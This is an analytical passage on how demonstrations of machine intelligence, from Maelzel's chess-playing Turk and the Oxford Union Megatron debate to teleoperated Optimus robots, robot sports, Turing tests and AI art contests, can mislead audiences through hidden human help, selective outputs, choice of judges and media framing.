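Poe's observations about the Turk were better than his logic, and the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* summarised them in June 1836. They concerned Maelzel's assistant, Schlumberger, who was in fact the hidden player. Schlumberger had no obvious duties, and people usually saw him with Maelzel, but never while the Turk was playing. When he fell ill in Richmond, the exhibitions stopped. Maelzel might have needed him to set up the machine, which would explain the stoppage but not his absence during every game.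 Maelzel could have answered the suspicion by asking Schlumberger to sit in the audience for one game.

Later inventors could operate a chess-playing figure without hiding a person inside it. In 1878 Charles Gumpel, a London maker of artificial limbs, exhibited one called Mephisto. A chess master in another room controlled it through mechanical and electrical links, so spectators could have searched the whole figure without finding anybody.

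### The Oxford Union, December 2021

At the Oxford Union, a language model called Megatron supplied speeches for both sides of a debate on the motion that AI will never be ethical. Its first speech, in favour, concluded that the only way to avoid an AI arms race was "to have no AI at all". It then produced a speech saying that AI would be ethical. The organisers, Alex Connock and Andrew Stephen, who ran a course on AI for business at Oxford's Saïd Business School, described the event in The Next Web's *We invited an AI to debate its own ethics* (2021).

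The model did not speak or respond to anyone in the chamber. Silicon UK reports that it contributed written arguments "that were read out". Somebody must therefore have prepared its contribution, at least by giving it a prompt and passing on the results. It is unclear whether anyone also selected the best results.

Choosing which output to show matters because language models usually answer the same prompt differently each time. Connock made this point when he organised a second debate in 2022, in which a model imitated Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Oscar Wilde and Winston Churchill. According to Saïd Business School, he said that at one stage "Shakespeare" had begun offering sonnets. Suppose only one attempt in ten gives a speech worth reading out. A person who runs the model 20 times will get at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. An audience that heard only that speech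 could easily overestimate the model.

Connock and Stephen did not say how many speeches they generated for the first debate or how they chose among them. They did report that Megatron could not make a case against the motion that data would become the century's most fought-over resource. Their reporting of this failure is some evidence that they weren't hiding all the bad results.

The published text also varies. In the organisers' article, one sentence reads "We [the AIs] are not smart enough to make AI ethical". The organisers added the bracketed words, which make the model seem to speak for machines. Saïd Business School's report prints the sentence without them. The BBC's Wakefield, in *AI argues for and against itself in Oxford Union debate*, took "we" to mean human beings. This seems at least as likely, because the model had learned from text written by people. The organisers also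 mark a gap before the conclusion about having no AI, while the school runs the sentences together. Reports also disagree about which speech contained a passage on embedding AI in human brains. Wakefield puts it in the speech against the motion, and Silicon UK puts it in the speech in favour.

The school described Megatron as "programmed to form its own views", but the model produced opposite opinions on request, which is poor evidence that it had formed any. The organisers also credited the model to the chip company Nvidia, but Thompson (2021) lists the 11-billion-parameter version the school named as the work of Facebook's AI researchers. The Facebook researchers had built on Nvidia's earlier model and trained theirs on the same news articles and Reddit posts that the organisers described. Outsiders therefore can't tell how good the model was at writing the speeches, though none of this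 suggests that a person wrote them.

### Sophia and Optimus

Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong, gave many public interviews from 2016. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted the robot citizenship. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, explained that Sophia could run on three kinds of software: a program that played back a speech people had written, a chatbot-like program that mostly chose from prepared replies, and an experimental research system.

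Prepared speeches and prepared replies are evidence of different abilities. A chatbot has to recognise roughly what the interviewer has said, while a playback program only has to start at the right time. A viewer who sees one fluent answer cannot tell which software produced it. Each of Sophia's appearances therefore has to be judged separately, and the company's general description isn't enough to do that.

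At Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots served drinks, talked to guests and played rock, paper, scissors. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions. The robots walked without outside control. Under Willis's classification, they were "compound" automata, in which machinery makes the movements but a concealed person can direct them.

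Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that Optimus could babysit, mow the lawn or teach, but he did not mention the operators during the webcast. At least one guest did ask, and Entrepreneur's *'Not Yet Fully Autonomous'* quotes the robot serving at the bar as answering, "Today, I am assisted by a human." If an operator was supplying the robot's voice, the admission came from that operator. *Tesla Engineer Admits Optimus Robots Were 'Human Assisted To Some Extent'* (Ashraf, 2024) reports a similar admission by a Tesla employee.

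Bloomberg's sources said Musk asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready. The short notice explains why Tesla used operators, but not why it didn't tell everyone. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, said he had been "fooled".

At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that people online thought an operator had been taking off a headset. That suspicion is reasonable, but the software might have copied the gesture, because Tesla has also trained its robots on the movements of workers wearing headsets. Two months earlier, Musk had said that other displays, including a martial arts routine, used AI and no remote control. The recorded commands from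 each event would show whether an operator was controlling the robot.

### Races and fights

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). Operators had to guide the robots throughout, and every robot that finished took more than two and a half hours (China Today, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*).

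A year later, on 19 April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 25 kilometres an hour. Its time was 12 per cent shorter than Jacob Kiplimo's human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The robot ran in "autonomous navigation mode", so it found its own way along the course.

Robots broke more records in August at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, which drew 2,056 robots, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). Robots raced each other, and the organisers compared their times with people's.

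| Distance | Robot's time in 2026 | Human world record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.86 seconds | 9.58 seconds |
| 400 metres | 38.15 seconds | 43.03 seconds |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The sprint times come from Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) and its report on the 400 metres, *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The second report also describes a robot that ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed.

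Remote control matters less in a sprint than in a half-marathon. No person could keep a two-legged machine upright at 11 metres a second by adjusting each joint, so the robot's software must do most of the balancing even if somebody else steers. People prepare that software, but they don't necessarily design the movements it produces. One winning robot ran with its hands in front of its face, although its engineers had planned a human arm swing. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) explains that this posture emerged from trial and error in simulation because it put less strain on the shoulders. In a half-marathon, finding the way is part of the task, so a robot that follows an operator's directions has done less than one that navigates for itself.

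On 18 September 2026, a San Francisco company called Robot Entertainment Kombat put Frankie LaPenna, a social media performer, in a cage with three humanoid robots in turn. LaPenna beat the first two and was doing well against the third until he got tired and asked to stop. Slashdot's *'Human Vs. Robot' Cage Match Was Illegal, Says California* (2026) quotes the Los Angeles Times as reporting that a human operator controlled the robots remotely. That matters because choosing when to kick or step back is most of the skill in a fight.

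Greenbaum (2026) reported the event under the headline *The Machines Have Won (Their First MMA Fight Against A Human)*, although a person had won two of the three bouts against a robot controlled by another person. The third bout does show that a robot can outlast a man, but any motor with enough power can do that. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "very unfair" to match a person with such a heavily motorised system.

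In *A TikTok Influencer Fought a Robot in the Octagon*, Prada (2026) notes that the operator wore a headset offstage and that the event promoted a virtual reality game in which people pilot fighting robots. LaPenna had experience performing stunts and knew how to exaggerate a fall. Prada describes a kick that sent LaPenna flying across the ring in the second bout, but doesn't mention that LaPenna went on to win that bout. Someone who saw only the kick would probably think the robot had won, so selective footage can mislead people even when it is genuine.

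On 23 September California's athletic commission ordered the company to stop, because any mixed martial arts event involving a human needs its approval. Barmann (2026) also reports the order in *That Humanoid Fighting Robot Startup on Van Ness*. The rule has nothing to do with who controls the robot, so a licence would protect the fighter but wouldn't necessarily give the audience that information.

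A robot-only league in China offers a better test of software. The company EngineAI supplies the robots, and each team writes the software for its own (Sherman, 2026, *Humanoid robot keeps fighting, even after his block was knocked off!*). Because the robots have similar bodies, a difference in results is more likely to come from the programs. *A damaged robot continued fighting after losing its head-mounted sensors* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that one robot lost its head, including the sensors in it, in July 2026 and kept fighting. A robot whose software balances it using sensors in its body could do this, but so could one steered by a person outside the ring.

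### Topic, timing and character

Organisers can also influence an audience without doing any of the machine's work. They can choose a topic that suits it, as IBM did when it chose preschool subsidies for Project Debater. At Oxford the topic was AI itself, which made ordinary sentences sound like admissions by the model about itself. Few newspapers would have reported a speech of the same quality on fishing quotas.

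A famous venue makes it seem that the machine has earned its place there. The Oxford event was part of a business course, but headline writers could truthfully say that an AI had debated at the Oxford Union. Jesus College, Cambridge, says it has used its access to the Cambridge Union for debates about technology, including one in which ChatGPT gave a speech with jokes and an appeal for votes. Timing can also add significance, as when the organisers of the 2014 Turing test announced their result on the anniversary of Turing's death.

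Giving a machine a name, a face, a voice or jokes encourages people to treat it as a character. One of LaPenna's opponents looked like the killer robot in the *Terminator* films, which made a remotely controlled machine seem to have intentions of its own. The media historian Simone Natale argues in *Deceitful Media* (2021) that such effects are central to AI, not an occasional abuse, because designers have long relied on people's readiness to see a mind behind a machine's responses. This argument fits ELIZA and Sophia well but chess less well, because what the audience imagines about the machine doesn't change who wins the game.

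Finally, organisers can stop after a win. A machine exactly as strong as Kasparov would have had about a 39 per cent chance of winning any one six-game match. If its owner had planned up to three matches and retired it after the first win, it would have had a 77 per cent chance (1 − 0.613³) of retiring as the winner. IBM lost in 1996, won in 1997 and then stopped. This doesn't show that IBM planned to stop after a win, but the final match is weaker evidence if the decision to stop depended on the result.

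Organisers reply that without some showmanship nobody would pay attention to the research. Connock called Megatron's appearance "a fascinating but completely relevant gimmick", and Wakefield reports that it was meant to start a conversation about the ethics of AI. It did get attention. The school says that other outlets translated the organisers' article into Turkish, Hungarian and Finnish. Showmanship may also bring in money for research that would otherwise have none.

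This is a good defence of the stage, the jokes and the famous venue, but not of keeping quiet about who did the work. The company behind the San Francisco fight was selling a game about piloting robots, so human control was part of the attraction, and videos of the fight still drew more than 10 million views. Tesla could have put a sign beside each robot listing which parts a person controlled. Some guests would have been less impressed, but only because they knew about the human control.

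### Records that would settle authorship

Organisers could settle most of these questions by keeping a few records. These records, like Deep Blue's logs, would be stronger evidence if an independent observer collected them during the event.

| Event | Human help | What would settle authorship |
|---|---|---|
| The Turk | Live operation | A game with Schlumberger in the audience and every door open at once |
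| Oxford Union, 2021 | Preparation; perhaps selection and editing | The exact model, every prompt and every output, with the text as read aloud |
| Sophia's conversations | Preparation; the amount varied | The software used for each answer, any scripts, and a log of human input |
| Optimus, October 2024 | Live operation of many interactions; none reported for walking | A log for each robot separating operators' speech and commands from the software's |
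| Beijing half-marathon, 2026 | Preparation | Navigation data and a record of all radio commands during the race |
| Robot Games sprints, 2026 | Preparation; any steering unclear | The control mode for each race and a record of any commands |
| San Francisco fights, 2026 | Live operation | The operator's commands beside the robot's movements, to show what the software added |
| Robot league in China, 2026 | Preparation by the teams | The software each team submitted, and a bout with outside signals blocked |

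## Who the judges are and what they are told

Even when the records show exactly who did what, a machine's score still depends on its judges. Organisers choose the judges, instruct them, and decide whether to tell them that a machine has entered, and each of these choices can change the score.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers, complained in 1995 that Turing's rules leave the judge unspecified, although a machine's success depends on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, reply that the judge is a critical part of the test, not a fault in it. If so, a report that a machine passed is incomplete unless it identifies the judge.

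In a 1952 BBC broadcast, Turing asked for a jury "who should not be expert about machines", as Shah and Warwick point out in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) suggests two reasons: experts tend to explain away any behaviour whose cause they understand, and a verdict from ordinary people would mark a change in what the public thinks of machines. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) warns that organisers who ignore where their judges come from may treat the habits of one community, probably educated Westerners, as normal human intelligence.

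### Readers who know how chatbots write

A judge's experience can make a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read batches of 60 non-fiction articles and mark each as human or AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

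Four of the first five readers never used language models for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then found four more people with similar experience, who did about as well on the same articles.

| Readers | Machine's articles recognised | People's articles wrongly marked as AI |
|---|---|---|
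| Four who did not use language models for writing | 56.7% | about 52% |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | 3.3% |

The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the experienced ones, at 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39. They took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine, and they expected people's grammar to be more correct. The experienced readers knew that people make more mistakes and which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The majority verdict of the five experienced readers was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

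There were only nine readers, and people who edit or write for a living may read more closely anyway, so familiarity with chatbots may not fully explain their accuracy. The skill was also rather narrow. One of the five recognised 26 of 30 articles by GPT-4o but only five of 30 by a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers had that model disguise its style. This reader had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Another wrongly marked 30 per cent of the human articles as AI in a batch that included articles by Anthropic's Claude, and this reader did not know the words Claude often uses.

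### Why chatbot use did not help in the Turing tests

Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how often they used chatbots or how much they said they knew about language models. Both findings can be true in at least three ways, although they seem to contradict each other.

"Uses chatbots" is too broad a category for describing judges. Some of the readers who failed in the study by Russell and colleagues did use language models, but not for writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may never notice which words it overuses, but grouping judges by how often they use chatbots would put that person with a professional editor who also uses one daily.

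The judges also had different clues. The articles ran to several hundred words in the model's ordinary style. GPT-4.5's persona prompt told it to keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops and use some slang. In a typical game of eight messages, half of them the judge's, the model might write 20 words in total, too few to include the kind of vague closing paragraph that helps an editor spot a machine.

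Four verdicts are weak evidence of how good a judge is. If a judge is right half the time, luck typically moves a score out of four by about 25 percentage points, but a score out of 60 by only about 6. A few excellent judges could easily go unnoticed among Jones and Bergen's 284 participants. They hadn't set out to recruit experts, and suggest doing so to find out whether anyone can reliably tell humans from machines.

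Knowing the subject is another kind of expertise. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model handled the slang and the facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who had never climbed might have missed that. In their own Finnish test, though, insider knowledge misled people. Judges who went by the language scored −0.35 on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) found no significant difference by judges' level of education when they judged whether a person or a machine had captioned a picture.

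### People taken for machines

Judges also have to recognise the humans, and many don't. Kevin Warwick was a hidden human at Bletchley Park in 2012, and none of the six judges who talked to him classed him as human. He had mentioned the characters of *The Good Life*, an old British television comedy, to one judge who had apparently never heard of it.

Shah and Warwick describe a student at the 2008 contest who kept returning the judge's questions instead of answering them. The judge marked him as a machine and explained that the student had "missed some questions". Returning questions may have helped Eugene Goostman in 2014. After the 2008 contest, two professors read a conversation with a teenage girl. One thought she was not human, and the other thought she was a man.

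Some judges are more suspicious than others without being more skilful. Shah and Warwick cite research in which experienced police investigators were no better than other people at detecting lies, but were more inclined to say that somebody was lying. Experts on machines might likewise be more inclined to call any partner a machine, human or not. In 2014 the organisers based Eugene's score only on how many judges failed to recognise it as a program, so a jury that marked every partner as a machine would have given it zero without showing any skill at telling people from machines.

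A study needs to report both kinds of error to show how well its judges can tell machine writing from human writing. The inexperienced readers correctly identified 57 per cent of the machine's articles but also mistook 52 per cent of the human-written ones for machine-written, so they did only slightly better than guessing.

### What the judges are asked to do

The wording of the question also affects how accurate judges are. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, judges did much better when asked to find GPT-5's answer than when asked to find the person's. Each judge saw one answer of each kind, so the two tasks are logically the same.

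The answers judges are allowed to give also affect the results. In *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Machine Performance in Practical Turing Tests*, Shah, Warwick and colleagues report that judges at Bletchley Park in 2012 took a machine for a person in five of 30 two-party tests, or 16.7 per cent, and were unsure in two more. Counting "unsure" as a success for the machine raises the figure to 23.3 per cent. In 60 three-party tests the figure was 13.3 per cent, and the researchers concluded that this format was almost twice as hard for the machines, a comparison that uses the 23.3 per cent figure. If unsure verdicts are not counted as successes, the difference between the formats falls to about one conversation in 30. With so few tests, chance could easily produce either difference.

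Judges in the three-party tests could also divide their five minutes as they liked. One exchanged seven messages with a machine that told jokes and three with the person, then marked both as human. Shah and colleagues ask whether a fixed number of questions would be better than a fixed time. A fixed number would at least stop a talkative program from taking up time meant for the person.

Judges' verdicts also depend on how many machines they expect to meet. Suppose machines give a certain reply three times as often as people do. A judge who knows that half the partners are machines should think it 75 per cent likely that the reply came from a machine. A judge who expects one partner in ten to be a machine should think it only 25 per cent likely, and would reasonably give the opposite verdict on the same words. Turing saw part of this problem in 1952, when he wanted the jury to meet real people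 some of the time so that it would not say "It must be a machine" without thinking.

The hidden humans get instructions as well. In 2012 the organisers asked them to be themselves but not to reveal who they were. When a judge asked one of them for a name, the person replied "I do not have a name", and the judge took the person for a machine. The chatbot Eugene was free to give its name. Letting the hidden humans invent names would have protected their identities just as well, without making them sound like computers.

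### Liking a work and identifying its maker

An organiser of a music or art contest can ask judges who made a work or how good it is. These are separate questions, because a listener may recognise a machine's song and still like it best, and a critic may find a painting dull without realising that a program made it.

The composer David Cope's program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence) recombined fragments of a composer's works according to patterns it had found. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a pianist play three pieces in Bach's style: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The listeners decided that EMI's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's came from the computer.

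The audience voted on which piece was by Bach, not which was best, though listeners may have assumed that the best piece must be Bach's. A listener who guessed would have picked EMI's piece one time in three, and even if everyone had guessed, some piece would have received the most votes. The result shows that EMI could produce a short piece that passed for Bach with that audience. It doesn't show how often EMI could do so, because the audience heard only one piece from each composer and Cope chose which of EMI's compositions to include.

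The art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair tested which work the judges preferred. Jason Allen won first prize and $300 in a digital art category for emerging artists, for a picture he made with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions. The entry was labeled "via Midjourney", but the two judges didn't know what Midjourney was. They later said they would have given Allen the prize even if they had known.

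Nobody had asked these judges to look for a machine, so their failure to notice one is poor evidence that they couldn't have spotted one. Their preference is better evidence, because they stood by it after learning that a program was involved. But Allen had spent weeks writing prompts, choosing among hundreds of results and retouching the one he chose, so the judges preferred the joint work of a person and a program.

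Other organisers have been stricter. An article on the Chinese portal Sina (2026) describes disputes over an AI-generated photograph that won first prize in Hohhot and an AI-generated work of calligraphy that won a prize in Dongguan. Organisers have mostly withdrawn the prize in such cases. The article attributes the disputes to the rules, most of which require only "original" work without specifying whether AI is allowed.

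### Poems with and without a label

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, of the University of Pittsburgh, asked both questions about poetry in 2024. They took poems by ten English-language poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT write others in the same styles. They used the first poems it produced instead of picking the best, which avoids the doubt about Cope's selection.

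In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, half of them written by ChatGPT, and said whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly but reliably worse than guessing. The five poems they were least likely to call human were all by human poets.

In the second, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Some believed a person had written them, some believed an AI had, and some had no information about the author. People generally rated ChatGPT's poems higher than the poets', but they rated poems lower when they thought an AI had written them.

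These results suggest why the readers did worse than chance. Porter and Machery think people liked the machine's poems more because they were easier to understand, and then assumed humans had written them because they expected to prefer human poetry. Most participants seldom read poetry, so a jury of poets or editors might prefer different poems.

Experiments with pictures have found the same effect of labels. In 2023 the psychologist Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures, each randomly labelled as made by a person or by an AI. People rated a picture as more beautiful, more profound and worth more when they thought a person had made it. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found a similar bias against art labelled as AI-made in six experiments with almost 3,000 people, some of whom had said they couldn't tell human and AI art apart.

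Judges who rate the same picture differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine made it aren't necessarily prejudiced. Somebody who pays more for a handmade chair than for an identical factory one isn't necessarily making a mistake about the chair, and "profound" may partly describe what a person meant by a work. But when contest judges know who made a work, their scores also reflect what they think of its maker, which blind judging avoids.

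Some juries probably favor AI work. Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer whose creator, Telisha Jones, writes the lyrics herself, won the main prizes at the first AI Music Awards in the United States in November 2026. Richwine and Ross (2026) report in *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators* that the voters were AI artists who belong to the Sonic Intelligence Academy, a company that makes AI music charts. They were unlikely to mark a song down for using AI, and the awards didn't compare the winners with musicians who work without it.

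### Six singers in Shanghai

China's 2026 AI gala, a television show recorded in Shanghai on 18 July, included what the broadcaster called a Turing test for singers. Six singers performed, one human and five AI, and the audience had to pick out the human. CCTV News (2026) reports that over 90 per cent of the audience mistook an AI singer for the human. The broadcaster's video platform (2026) said that the machines had passed "perfectly".

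A second Sina article (2026), by an entertainment account, reports that 9.76 per cent of 700 listeners picked the right singer. No whole number of correct answers out of 700 gives that percentage, since 68 would be 9.71 per cent and 69 would be 9.86. But 68 out of 697 does, so perhaps a few people didn't vote.

An error rate of 90 per cent is slightly worse than guessing. With one human among six singers, a judge who guesses is wrong five times out of six, or about 83 per cent of the time.

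| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two singers | 50% | 50% |
| Guessing among six singers | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Gala audience | 9.8% | 90.2% |

The audience therefore did about 7 percentage points worse than guessing, not 40. The five AI singers split the wrong votes and each received about 18 per cent of the audience's votes on average, so the typical AI singer did not fool 90 per cent of the listeners.

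If 697 people had guessed independently, about 116 would have been right, and a result as low as 68 would almost never happen. But they all heard the same six performances. If half the audience had picked one warm AI voice as the human and the rest had guessed among the other five, the human would have received 10 per cent of the votes, close to the reported figure. The result could reflect that one voice, or one human singer who sounded unusually polished, more than AI singing in general. To find out, the organisers would have to publish the votes for each singer and repeat the test with other human singers.

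Listeners who judge more voices seem to do a little better. Lancaster University's *Music editions* (2026) describes a test with AI and human singing voices in which the average score was 4.92 out of 9 after 883 responses. If each answer was a choice between human and AI, guessing would average 4.5, so the listeners did only slightly better than chance.

*Human or AI* (Thanh, 2026) cites a survey by the French streaming service Deezer in which 97 per cent of listeners could not distinguish AI music from human performances, an even more striking figure than the gala's. But the paper doesn't say what the listeners had to do, and the percentage means little without the number of choices they made. If they had to label three songs correctly to succeed, for instance, 87.5 per cent of those guessing at random would fail.

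### One machine, two juries

In Jones and Bergen's results, LLaMa without a persona passed when Prolific participants were the judges but clearly failed when students were. It met the researchers' standard for passing with the Prolific participants because it did not score significantly below chance. The hidden humans came from the same two groups as the judges, so the machine also faced different rivals.

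The readers in the study by Russell and colleagues all judged the same articles, which allows a cleaner comparison. Suppose GPT-4o enters a contest in which 30 judges each read one of its articles and one by a person. Let *t* be the share of GPT-4o's articles that such judges recognise as AI, and *f* the share of people's articles that they wrongly mark as AI.

- Under a rule like that of 2014, the machine scores whenever a judge takes its article for human, which happens with probability 1 − *t*.
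- In a forced choice, the machine wins outright if the judge marks its article as human and the person's as AI. This has probability (1 − *t*)*f*.
- If the judge would give both articles the same label, suppose that the judge tosses a coin. Adding half of those cases gives a win rate of (1 − *t* + *f*)/2.

| | Inexperienced jury | Experienced jury |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| *f* | 52% | 3.3% |
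| Judges who take the machine for human, out of 30 | 13 | 2 |
| Win rate in a forced choice | 48% | 5% |

The machine comfortably passes the 2014 standard with the first jury and fails it badly with the second. In the forced choice, the first jury can barely tell the machine from a person, while the second almost always can. The figures are for written articles and a 2024 model, so they don't predict the result of a conversation or of a contest with a newer model.

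The choice of judges depends on the claim being tested. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes how well a machine does against the average judge from how well it does against the best one. A newspaper that wants to know whether its readers would notice machine-written articles should test ordinary readers. Anyone who claims that the articles are indistinguishable from human work has to test them on the best judges, such as editors.

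Most real juries mix experienced and inexperienced judges, and changing a few of them can reverse the result. Replacing an inexperienced judge with an experienced one lowers the expected number of judges fooled by 0.36. With eight experienced judges among the 30, the machine would fool 10.1 on average, just above the ten Eugene needed in 2014, but a ninth would lower the average to 9.8.

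## What the public concluded

A contest can attract attention, change what people believe machines can do, or lead governments to act, but evidence of one effect isn't evidence of the others. Someone may watch every game of a Go match without changing their opinion of AI, and a minister may cite the match to support spending that officials had already planned. There is plenty of evidence that people heard about the famous contests, but much less about what they believed afterwards.

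### "Computer fools half of human panel"

Most people learned of the results from headlines. On 9 November 1991, the day after the first Loebner contest, the San Jose Mercury News printed "Computer fools half of human panel". This was true of Weintraub's program, but "Humans beat all six computers" would have been equally true of the contest. Shieber also quotes a Boston Herald headline, "Test a breakthrough in artificial intelligence", which is harder to defend because the winning program used much the same methods as ELIZA, then about 25 years old.

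Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test". Dennett threatened to sue on behalf of the prize committee, and Weintraub apparently dropped the claim.

Epstein, the organiser, saw little progress since ELIZA, but in his article about the event he wrote that thinking computers would be "a new race" and asked whether they should vote and pay taxes. Before the contest, the organisers had told the Guardian they were confident that a system would pass within 10 to 20 years, but it took about 34. Epstein's beliefs that progress had been slow and would soon be fast were consistent, but the contest supported neither, because it was the first and there were no earlier scores to compare.

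Discover (1992) was more sceptical, joking that the prize had gone to the program that sounded least like the computer HAL being shut down in the film *2001*. But the magazine also said the contest had usefully revived the question of what it means for a computer to be intelligent.

### The "historic milestone" of 2014

The University of Reading announced Eugene Goostman's result on 8 June 2014, the day after the event. The figures the organisers published the next year support a weaker claim.

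| What the university announced | What the data support |
|---|---|
| Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human | Six of 30 judges (20%) marked it as human, and four were unsure |
| A program passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time | Turing predicted roughly this error rate but did not make it a pass mark |
| A program had passed Turing's test for the first time | Eugene got the minimum score under the organisers' rule, and its true rate may have been below 30% |
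| Eugene was a "supercomputer" (the university later changed this) | Eugene was a chatbot |

The University of Reading also quoted Warwick as calling the result a "wake-up call to cybercrime". Programs that pose as people can help criminals, but a test in which six judges believed one was human gives little evidence of how large the danger was.

*Turing Test 2014* (2014), a blog post of 10 June, said that many news reports had copied the phrase "historic milestone". It called Eugene at best "an incremental advance in chatbot software". Metro had already published a rebuttal on 9 June. Imperial College London lists Metro, the BBC, BuzzFeed, the Telegraph and the International Business Times as outlets that carried Shanahan's objections.

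Some corrections were only partial. New Atlas' *Eugene Goostman chatbot claimed to have passed Turing Test* (2014) has a note dated 10 June explaining that the editors changed the language because of the controversy. The headline now describes the pass as a claim, but the picture caption still says Eugene "has passed the Turing Test", and the article still calls the chatbot a supercomputer program.

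The critics mostly disputed the pass mark and the use of a foreign teenager as a persona, but did not dispute the 33 per cent figure. *Turing Test 2014* repeats it and accepts that the organisers seemed to have run the test reasonably well. The critics could hardly have known that four of the ten judges had only been unsure, because the organisers had not yet published the verdicts. Shanahan's rebuttal also made a misleading comparison with PARRY, which he said had fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972. Guessing would have produced about the same figure.

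Nobody seems to have surveyed the public after the 1991 or 2014 event. We know what newspapers printed, but not whether readers believed it or whether the people who saw the 2014 announcement also saw the corrections.

### How many people followed AlphaGo

Public attention is much better documented for the March 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, reported that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams and that a hashtag about the match received 200 million page views on the social network Weibo. It also reported that sales of Go boards rose in Korea and that more Americans searched for the rules.

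The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that the YouTube broadcast of the first game peaked at 99,896 viewers, about one two-thousandth of the Weibo number. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things, and neither is the number of people who followed the match. The Weibo number counts page views, so a person who opens a page 20 times adds 20, whereas the YouTube peak counts only people watching one channel at the same moment. YouTube is also blocked in China, where much of the audience lived.

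Many anecdotes also describe the mood in Korea. petterhol.me's *The man machine battle moves beyond the board* (2016), a blog post written during the match, describes restaurants and students watching Go on ordinary television, which the writer had never seen before. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeats a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's remark that many people drank alcohol after one of Lee's defeats. These stories are good evidence that the match interested people who did not normally follow Go, but we can learn little from them about what most Koreans thought about AI.

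### Belief before and after

The best evidence of a change in belief comes from a study of whether people's friendships affect how well they predict events. For *Social networks and inference about unknown events* (2017), Bae, Cha and colleagues asked students at Seoul National University about the match beforehand and questioned many of them again a month after the first game.

Before the match, 33 of the 43 students in the main analysis (77 per cent) expected Lee to win all or most of the games, and only ten correctly predicted that AlphaGo would win the first game. Of the 37 students who answered in April, about 80 per cent rated AlphaGo as the better player, but only about ten thought it was "highly superior". None of those who had been confident in Lee still thought he was better.

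This is good evidence that the match changed these students' minds about Go. The researchers questioned the same people twice, and nothing else seems likely to have changed their views so much in a month. The change was reasonable, given that AlphaGo had won 4–1. But the sample was small and came from one elite university, and the wording of the questions changed between the two surveys. More importantly, a student could decide that AlphaGo was better at Go without changing any opinion about what AI could do in medicine or at work.

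Surveys about AI in general don't show whether opinion changed. On 18 March 2016, YouGov (2016) asked 5,018 British adults whether the future possibilities of AI made them more excited or more afraid, and the answers split 31, 32 and 37 per cent. No earlier survey had used the same question, so there is no way to tell whether the match had any effect. YouGov also introduced the question by telling people that a program had beaten "the world champion", which may have influenced their answers. But Lee was ranked fourth in the world at the time, according to Lynn, who wrote about the match while Lee was losing 2–0.

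A British Science Association survey published at about the same time found that 60 per cent of the public feared AI would take over jobs and 36 per cent feared it would destroy humanity. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) reports these figures and adds that many South Koreans now feared AI more. The British figures come from a single survey. The statement about South Korea may well be true, but it is anecdotal because Conn bases it on news reports.

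### The stories told about the machines

Companies tried to influence the public's conclusions. Bory found that IBM and the broadcasters presented the 1997 chess match as a conflict between humanity and an opaque, humanlike machine. In 2016, DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a transparent machine that was not humanlike and that people could cooperate with.

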